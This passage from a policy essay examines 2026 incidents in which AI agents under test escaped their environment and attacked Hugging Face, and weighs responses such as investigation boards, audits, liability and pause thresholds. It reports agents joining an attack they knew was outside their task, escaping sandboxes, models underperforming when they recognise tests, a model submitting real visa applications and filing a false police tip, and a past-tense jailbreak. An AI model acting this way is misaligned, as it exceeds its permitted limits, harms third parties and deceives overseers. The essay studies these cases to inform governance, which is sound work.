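Since the elections, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

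### States and the European Union

American states have been more willing to legislate. California and Illinois have passed AI laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 although the technology industry had asked for a veto. A 2025 California law already requires developers of the most capable models to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, and more than 20 other state attorneys general have joined him in asking Congress to regulate AI.

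Some governments have moved to weaken AI regulation. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complains that this removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Trump's order of December 2025 also set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

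In August the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that break its AI Act. The timing is a coincidence, since legislators had adopted the act in 2024. The California law, passed in 2025, also predates the incidents. Most of the binding rules that now apply to these companies are therefore not a response to the incidents.

### AI in the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

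The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills, so the result is weaker evidence of fear about rogue agents than it looks. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that candidates in both parties campaigned on those bills, on jobs and on children's use of chatbots. Congress has had similar priorities. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The other law likely to pass before January concerns the sale of AI chips to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy.

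The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, but they can't easily make law alone. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes that most bills require, and 11 in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto from Trump. Democrats also disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

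A new bipartisan House group on AI safety intends to investigate whenever an AI system malfunctions. A campaign called Irreplaceable, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, is spending more than a million dollars to demand a halt to frontier AI. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, told AP that a federal law seems more likely to her now than it did a year ago.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

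People disagree about what the incidents mean, which affects what they want done. Some call the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) uses the same term and reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat.

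Others think the language excuses the companies. Techdirt says that calling software "rogue" misleadingly treats it as a person. A LinkedIn post quoted in The National (2026) complains that the press discussed rogue models and "not what OpenAI just did". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity and secondarily an apology.

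Hutchins may be right about the tone of the announcement. But the record is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suggestion that the incident itself was a stunt. Hugging Face made the attack public while OpenAI was still asking whether it was a victim.

The critics are more convincing about responsibility. OpenAI chose to disable safeguards, mistakenly gave many agents impossible tasks and ran them in an environment they could escape. The word "rogue" makes all of this sound like the model's doing. "Control incident" is a better term because it describes what happened without implying that the operator was blameless. The examples from NIST, the NSA and CISA include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error.

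Yet the incidents differed from ordinary security failures in that the software the environment was supposed to contain was itself searching for the mistake. An ordinary misconfiguration may sit unnoticed for years until somebody attacks. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its defences, another model still found a way out. Each escape may have an ordinary cause, as the essay from *AI as Normal Technology* argues about July, but such causes seem to keep arising, and agents are getting better at finding them.

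### The explanations after five months

The months before July fit the view that organisations explain warnings away, though not conclusively. Agents had misbehaved twice in the same system, and the tests continued. Afterwards, nobody at OpenAI could deny that something had happened, and the company changed its practices within weeks. By Vaughan's theory, OpenAI would be treating the absence of accidents as proof of safety, as NASA did, if it restored internet access after a quiet year because there had been no trouble. It would have learned something if it restored access because outsiders had tested the new safeguards and failed to break them.

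Perrow would expect new kinds of accident to appear as engineers fix the old ones, and so far they have. The July escape involved a different flaw from the one that caused the outage, and the September escape happened despite defences that OpenAI had built in response to July. But agents search for flaws, so the run of new ones may have a simpler explanation, that the defences were poor from the start.

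If those who profit from a hazard delay action, we would expect short pauses and voluntary promises, and that is mostly what has happened. Federal officials have issued advice but no new binding rules for developers. The companies aren't the only reason. The employees in their letter and Amodei in his essay asked the government to do more, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Trump has resisted anything that might slow an industry he regards as an engine of the stock market. This is still delay for the sake of profit, but the government is now protecting that profit for its own reasons.

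Voters look less neglectful than Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest. Most think AI is moving too fast, and many voted with it in mind, before any AI disaster had happened. However, they already pay higher electricity bills, so their interest in data centres doesn't show that they would reward a politician for preventing a catastrophe they never see. No election has yet tested this separately.

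Sceptics can claim the most support from these months. The errors were small enough to recover from, they came to light within weeks or months, and people corrected several of them without waiting for a law. This closely fits the trial and error that Wildavsky favoured. But Hugging Face and a volunteer programmer bore some of the risk of other people's trials without having agreed to it, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first noticed the attack.

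Five months is too short to tell whether any of this will last. In Gallagher's study, flood insurance take-up rose after a flood and took nine years to fall back. A survey in the first year would have found only the rise. All five explanations allow for a burst of activity after a shock, so their predictions for the second half of 2026 are mostly the same.

No one can tell from the number of disclosures whether the danger is growing. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations after it began a broad review of its agents' activity, so part of the apparent increase comes from looking harder. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would need to know how many agents ran, what tasks they had and which safeguards were on, and no company regularly publishes all three.

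The lack of a federal law is also poor evidence that Congress will never pass one. The drug law of 1962 came less than three months after the thalidomide story broke, but the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. If Congress took 17 months again, a law prompted by the attack on Hugging Face would come in December 2027.

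## Whether AI will leave time to learn from accidents

Airlines and nuclear operators could learn from accidents because society survived each one and had time to act before the next. Some people who warn about AI doubt that it will allow either, because the first catastrophe might be too large to recover from and AI might improve faster than governments can write rules. Smaller accidents could serve as warnings, but only if people notice them and identify the right cause.

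### No second chance

*Warning shots a theory*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone and that nobody can count on a smaller one happening first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to frontier AI, go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could respond that the solution is a smarter system.

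This assumes that an AI system's abilities all mature together, which they haven't so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the science, calls current abilities "jagged" because the best systems do some very hard tasks well and fail at easier ones. A system that was good at hacking but bad at judging its chances might well try something and fail in public. Companies also replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might act before it was ready. A warning is not guaranteed, but Yudkowsky and Soares are probably too sure that there would be none.

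Even a small chance that an accident will be irreversible makes trial and error much riskier. Suppose an industry needs ten serious accidents to become safe, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being irreversible. Thechance of recovering from all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the risk per accident is 0.1 per cent, the chance of recovering from all ten rises to 99 per cent. Nobody knows which of these two levels of risk is closer to that of AI accidents.

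### A comparison of speeds

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. An earlier METR estimate was seven months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and becomes 8 times as long. The table applies both rates to some of the faster responses to past disasters and discoveries.

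| Response | Time taken | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law after the thalidomide story | under 3 months | up to 1.7 times | up to 1.3 times |
| Two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* | 17 months | 19 times | 5.4 times |
| Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole report | 28 months | 128 times | 16 times |

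Suppose an AI model that can do eight hours of human work causes an accident. At the faster rate, the best models could do about 19 hours of work by the time governments had agreed on measures as modest as the Chernobyl conventions, and 64 hours after a year. A law designed around the model that caused the accident might be out of date before it took effect.

But a law doesn't have to be about a particular model. The American drug law of 1962 requires proof that a drug works, and regulators can apply it to drugs that nobody had thought of in 1962. A duty to report incidents would likewise apply to new AI models. Companies can also respond faster than legislatures, as OpenAI did when it changed its training within weeks. A pause slows the growth in capabilities while people work out what went wrong.

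### Why the comparison is rough

Task length mostly measures ability at software tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

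The doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons are also uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take to do the tasks. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in those estimates could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

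The speed measured on benchmarks may still not apply to ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. These data cover only four months at one company, but they come from real research work, which is more relevant here than benchmarks.

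The harm an AI system does depends on what it can access, what it or its user is trying to do, and whether anyone can stop it, so even a perfect measure of task length would not measure danger. Stealing a password may take minutes, while a month-long programming job may be harmless. Models that can do tasks eight times as long might be no more dangerous, or they might be able to do something harmful that earlier models could not.

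The trend could also speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow that year or the next, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. No clear sign of a slowdown had appeared by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

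Progress could instead speed up if AI does more of the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. If the finding is right, there is less time to check each model before it helps to build the next.

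### Conditions for a warning shot

People may survive an accident and still do nothing about the larger danger. Researchers who favour a halt to the most advanced AI have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot that would lead governments to restrain AI. The event has to be likely, and it has to come while prevention is still possible. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, or people will get used to it. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development instead of persuading them to invest more. Finally, a workable response has to be ready, as in Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

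Somebody could plausibly start a pandemic with AI's help, because AI can already help more people do dangerous work with viruses and the safeguards are imperfect. Such a pandemic would be visceral and sudden, and it would surprise most people. But it might not be timely, because a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

Attribution is a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about the origins of Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza. Even if investigators proved that a virus came from a laboratory, the virus might contain no evidence that AI had helped create it. The AI company's records of the conversations might show this, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts, or run a model on private computers that no company monitored.

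The pandemic would also do little to turn people against AI. Doctors would probably use AI to look for treatments, and companies could argue that the world needed more AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this response and point out that Covid-19 did not lead to a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident was possible.

However, the condition about opposition to AI means this tests whether an accident would lead to a halt, rather than whether anyone would learn from it. If governments responded to the pandemic by checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling masks, a repeat would be less likely or less deadly, even if AI development sped up. Advocates of resilience would count that as a success. People can also turn against a technology after a disaster it didn't cause, as Europeans did with genetically modified food after mad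 cow disease.

The attack on Hugging Face met most of the conditions better than this pandemic would. It was sudden, OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days of the attack's disclosure, and members of Congress had bills ready. But nobody was hurt, so it was much less visceral.

Harm that builds up slowly may never produce such a moment. Police have used drones to drop tear gas, and armies now send armed robots into battle. Each step caused some local outrage or a few news stories, and soldiers may welcome a machine that goes into danger in their place. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace, and the harm from asbestos had all three features.

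### Preparing people to understand an accident

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a disaster becomes a warning only for people who already have a way to interpret it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

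Her own example is her reaction to ChatGPT. She had studied arguments about whether a computer could ever use language like a person, so when she saw ChatGPT do it, she concluded that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she left her job and started the campaign. Most people who tried ChatGPT did not react this way, which fits her argument.

But teaching people what to expect can also make them see it when it isn't there, as happened to the flu specialists who expected a pandemic in 1976. A comment under Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, people can disagree about whether an incident is proof of danger or a bug that is easy to fix. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also raises the worry that political groups now get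 such different news that they may not even agree on what happened.

One remedy is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests getting politicians and military leaders to agree in advance that a particular demonstration or event would call for action. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended something similar after the swine flu affair. Such an agreement would also bind the people giving the warning, who would have to name events that would not count as grounds for action.

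Some evidence suggests that people can change their minds without a disaster. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by a reader of an AI forum who had known the arguments for years but became frightened only after the agent attacks of 2026. One such reader is hardly typical, but polls also show widespread concern. *Warning shots a theory* predicts that politicians will act once they realise that their own lives are at risk, just as governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. This comparison weakens the argument, because the American government's first response was to try to build the bomb before Germany could.

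### Retraining and diagnosis

People who recognise a warning and want to act on it still need to know what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and saw how the pure oxygen in the cabin and the design of the hatch had made it deadly. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

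When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually train it further until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This can work without anyone learning why the model misbehaved, because training adjusts the billions of numbers that produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after news reports had linked it to delusions and suicides.

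Bengio and colleagues agree that nobody can yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. They add that when developers correct a model's behaviour without understanding it, the correction can fail. For example, researchers got around some models' training to refuse harmful requests simply by putting the requests in the past tense.

But people can prevent a disaster from recurring without fully understanding its cause. Nobody in 1854 knew what organism caused cholera, but removing the handle of the Broad Street pump kept people from drinking the water. Investigators could not trace the attack on Hugging Face to particular numbers inside a model, but they established that many agents had been given impossible tasks and had a way out of their test environment, both of which OpenAI could correct. Such fixes block a route to harm without removing the tendency that caused it, so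 they should become less reliable as agents get better at finding other routes.

### What makes AI easier to learn from

In some ways AI accidents are easier to study than plane crashes. Agents leave logs, and the investigators of the July attack had more than a thousand transcripts. Researchers can also rerun the same model under the same conditions, which nobody can do with the crew of a crashed plane. A model that misbehaves once in a hundred attempts should produce about ten examples in a thousand. If a thousand attempts produce none, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

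That is still not very reassuring for a model that people use millions of times a day, since 0.3 per cent of a million is 3,000. Repeated tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers learn little about how it will behave in real use.

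AI's biggest advantage is how quickly it can be corrected. Five years after the manufacturer proposed a change to Concorde's water deflectors, British Airways had modified its aircraft but Air France still had not. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A fault in a popular model also reaches every customer as quickly as a correction does.

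Sceptics add that AI can do large-scale harm only after organisations have given it control over something important, which takes years. This delay is a good reason to expect most accidents in hospitals, banks and power companies to start small. It offers much less protection against accidents inside AI companies, which use their newest models long before anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and by Rodriguez's account, Anthropic had three internal models in the autumn that were better than any the public had seen.

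### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before they know most of this. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for good evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Evidence arrives slowly, partly because scientists don't understand the models and partly because companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Bengio and colleagues think progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, so governments can't tell how long they can safely wait.

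David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) quotes his claim that by the time a technology's harmful effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the pollution. By the time it was obvious, whole cities depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a technology gains supporters with an interest in keeping it.

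The history of the car also shows that the dilemma isn't absolute. Collingridge thought nobody could have predicted the problem of lead in petrol in 1908. Yandell Henderson predicted it in 1925, when manufacturers could still have chosen another additive. For a few years people had a good warning and could have acted on it, but they didn't.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo them at little cost. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. He is right, but a rough prediction is enough to show that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't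 withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

AI is now at both stages of the dilemma. At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week by early 2026, so a general ban would already be costly and slow. Agents that do weeks of work alone are much newer, and changing how companies use them should be easier now than in five years. The dilemma is worse than Collingridge described when a disaster is irreversible, because control after the harm would be impossible.

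### What would settle the matter

If companies published how much work their AI finishes without help, and outsiders checked the figures, this would settle part of the argument about speed by showing whether Naam or the benchmarks are closer to the truth. Governments could then compare the rate of improvement with the months they take to respond to an incident.

Investigators could also test whether people can learn from AI failures. After an incident, they could publish what they think caused it, predict the conditions under which it should happen again, and run the model under those conditions. They could then check whether the remedy still works in the next model. If old faults keep returning in new models, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that retraining is no substitute for diagnosis. If the faults mostly stay fixed, learning from AI accidents is more like learning from aviation accidents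 than AI's critics think.

A public record of incidents and near misses, including how many agents were running and what safeguards were in place, could also help show whether accidents get worse gradually. If moderate harm became more common before severe harm appeared, that would support the people who expect warnings. A jump from trivial incidents to a very serious one would support those who don't, but it could be recorded only if people survived it.

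Small accidents, however many, cannot prove that the first very large one will be survivable. Researchers can test only some of what survival would depend on, such as whether models hide their abilities from evaluators, or whether companies can shut down thousands of agents that are trying to keep running. Failing such tests would be strong evidence of danger, but passing them would show only that the models tested were controllable under those conditions.

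## What each explanation recommends for governing AI

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. A fine will do little to stop a manager who sincerely believes a launch is safe. If a company already knows about a danger and profits from it, a better reporting form will not help much. The table lists the remedies that follow from each explanation.

| Explanation | Remedy | Where people have tried it | What exists for AI in late 2026 |
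|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations explain warnings away | Independent investigators, blame-free reporting of near misses, objections that managers must answer | Aviation | Voluntary reporting to federal agencies; two bills to create an investigation board |
| Some accidents cannot be foreseen | Looser coupling, or giving up some systems | Air traffic control, stock exchanges, nuclear power in Germany | Government advice to favour reversible uses; OpenAI's limits on internet access in training |
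| Those who profit from a hazard delay action | Liability, compulsory audits, inspectors the industry does not pay | Asbestos, nuclear insurance, factory pollution | Voluntary audits under the White House accord; bills on liability and government review |
| Voters and governments neglect prevention | Rules drafted early, protected funding, commitments to act at a stated threshold | Ozone treaties, Taiwan's hospitals | Company policies with thresholds, which some laws require but companies can rewrite |
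| Warnings look clear only afterwards, and trial and error works | Defences useful against many threats, rules that expire unless renewed | Emergency planning, security at American chemical plants | Scattered work on cyber defence; little sign of expiring rules |

### Investigators, near misses and dissent

Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone would help much, because organisations can drift towards disaster while following every rule. They want outsiders to look for what insiders have stopped noticing, with the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model.

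The board publishes its findings and cannot punish anyone. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. The board also lets manufacturers' engineers take part in investigations, because they know the aircraft best. This speeds up the work, but it means a company with something to lose is helping to find the cause.

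The board's main weakness is that it can only make recommendations. It issued 50 after the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that the board has since called the aviation regulator's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable". One of the disputed proposals would require more aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. In simulations, this equipment would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before impact.

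AI has no such board, and companies largely investigate their own incidents, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* points out. Two bills would change this. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November, would put a board inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* notes that the board's reviews would not assign liability. Neither board could make rules, so each would depend on others to act on its advice, and AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the aviation regulator.

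Both bills also focus mainly on cyber incidents, which may be too narrow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. These incidents were not hacks in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether either board would investigate them.

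NASA's system for reporting near misses works partly because NASA can't punish the pilots who use it. The aviation regulator had started its own scheme a year earlier, in 1975, but pilots distrusted it. NASA removes names from the reports. Pilots must report a mistake within ten days to be protected from a penalty, and the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The White House has said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process. His department also buys AI, so companies may hesitate to tell it everything.

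The existing legal duties have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make companies routinely share what they learn with competitors. GovAI wants the reporting duty to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, and wants companies to preserve specified data for investigators. Eurasia Review adds that an agent's own explanation of what it did cannot replace logs that the agent could not alter.

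The third remedy concerns people inside the company. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to someone not responsible for release dates, and to have the power to delay a release. Managers would have to answer objections in writing. This would have helped the *Challenger* engineers, but a written answer can become a formality. The US State Department has had a similar rule since the 1970s. In July 2021 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. Their superiors replied, and Kabul fell the next month, before the withdrawal was complete. So a duty to answer is much more useful if the objector can also stop or delay the decision.

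### Looser coupling, or doing without

Perrow thought some systems were too dangerous to keep. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but was willing to tolerate and improve others, including aviation. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligent AI.

Giving up a technology has drawbacks too. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors sooner, and it shut the last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the early closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced part of the lost electricity. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so a ban would sacrifice future benefits rather than existing ones. Those benefits could still be large, and nobody can estimate them well.

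Looser coupling is a milder remedy. In guidance published in May, CISA and its partners advise organisations to favour reversible uses of AI agents. In Chatham House's recommendations on AI, a "circuit breaker" blocks a model's output when that output meets a dangerous condition, such as solving the main problem facing someone planning a chemical attack. A "kill switch" pauses or shuts down the whole system.

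Circuit breakers, which stock exchanges have used since the crash of 1987, can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when they fell by 7 per cent. As prices approached the limit, traders rushed to sell before they were locked out, which seems to have pushed prices down faster. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in four days. The American version has wider limits and has worked better. An AI kill switch could also backfire if hospitals or banks relied on the system it turned off, so they would need a way to work without it.

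### Liability and audits

Liability works only if the victims know who hurt them and the company can pay. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits. The trust it set up for victims has at times paid only 5 per cent of a claim's value.

The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each operator must insure its plant, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators share the next part of the bill, for a total of about $16 billion. AI companies could do something similar, which would also give each of them a reason to worry about the most careless developer, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. But Congress originally limited nuclear liability to help the industry grow, and losses above the limit may fall on victims or taxpayers. Fressoz would recognise the scheme as a safety measure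 that also helps a dangerous industry.

Finding out who caused the harm may be harder with AI agents. Parnes reports that the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Victims can't sue over an attack they don't know about. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer or operator.

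Audits are supposed to find problems before anyone is hurt. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups argued that audits of AI models must be compulsory and independent, because companies decide how much voluntary access to give. The strongest evidence for independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Normally each factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. The economists assigned other auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

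Independence may achieve less for AI, because a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A bill he introduced in November, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them, or 60 with an extension, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. Such access is now voluntary, and President Trump's order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing under the voluntary scheme.

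Gottheimer's bill would let a company release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Barkett and colleagues would probably object, because they want every stage of a release to depend on positive evidence of safety. When release is the default, those urging caution have to prove the danger, as the engineers had to before *Challenger*'s last flight. But without a deadline, a slow agency could keep a useful and harmless model from the public indefinitely, the kind of harm Wildavsky worried about. A deadline makes sense only if the agency has enough staff to meet it.

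### Thresholds and the February 2026 change

When a company or government commits to act once a threshold is reached, it makes the hard decision before it is under pressure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require AI developers to have the kind of safety policy that leading companies elsewhere already publish. Under a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, developers take extra precautions at a "yellow line" and may have to restrict development or release at a "red line". The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define at least one level that current models have not reached and to estimate when models might pass the highest level, which gives officials time to prepare.

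Anthropic was an early supporter of such policies. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead, and a promise that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what competitors did. Under the new policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause when competition is closest, which is also when it is under the most pressure to take risks. Barkett and colleagues suggested that revisions which follow competition are a sign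 of drift, and by that test this one looks like drift. However, the new policy also introduced public risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about the risks.

The law did not prevent any of this. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change the framework if they publish the new version with their reasons. A threshold set by law is harder to abandon. Under rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a bank that scores above a set level of importance to the world economy automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Congress weakened banking thresholds in 2018, but it had to hold a public vote to do so. Companies that fear pausing alone could also promise to pause if their main competitors made the same promise and inspectors could check that everyone kept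 it.

Funding needs similar protection. The American nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, so its income depends less on whether voters are thinking about nuclear accidents. The companies pay but don't choose their inspectors, as in Gujarat. CISA, by contrast, has to ask Congress for money every year.

### Preparing for an AI crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that binding international rules on frontier AI may be possible only after a crisis. It recommends that governments prepare now for the short period when such rules could pass. Its examples are the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. WannaCry cost Britain's health service £92 million, and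 Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. But the study found that hardly any international rules followed, because no institution had the authority or a plan.

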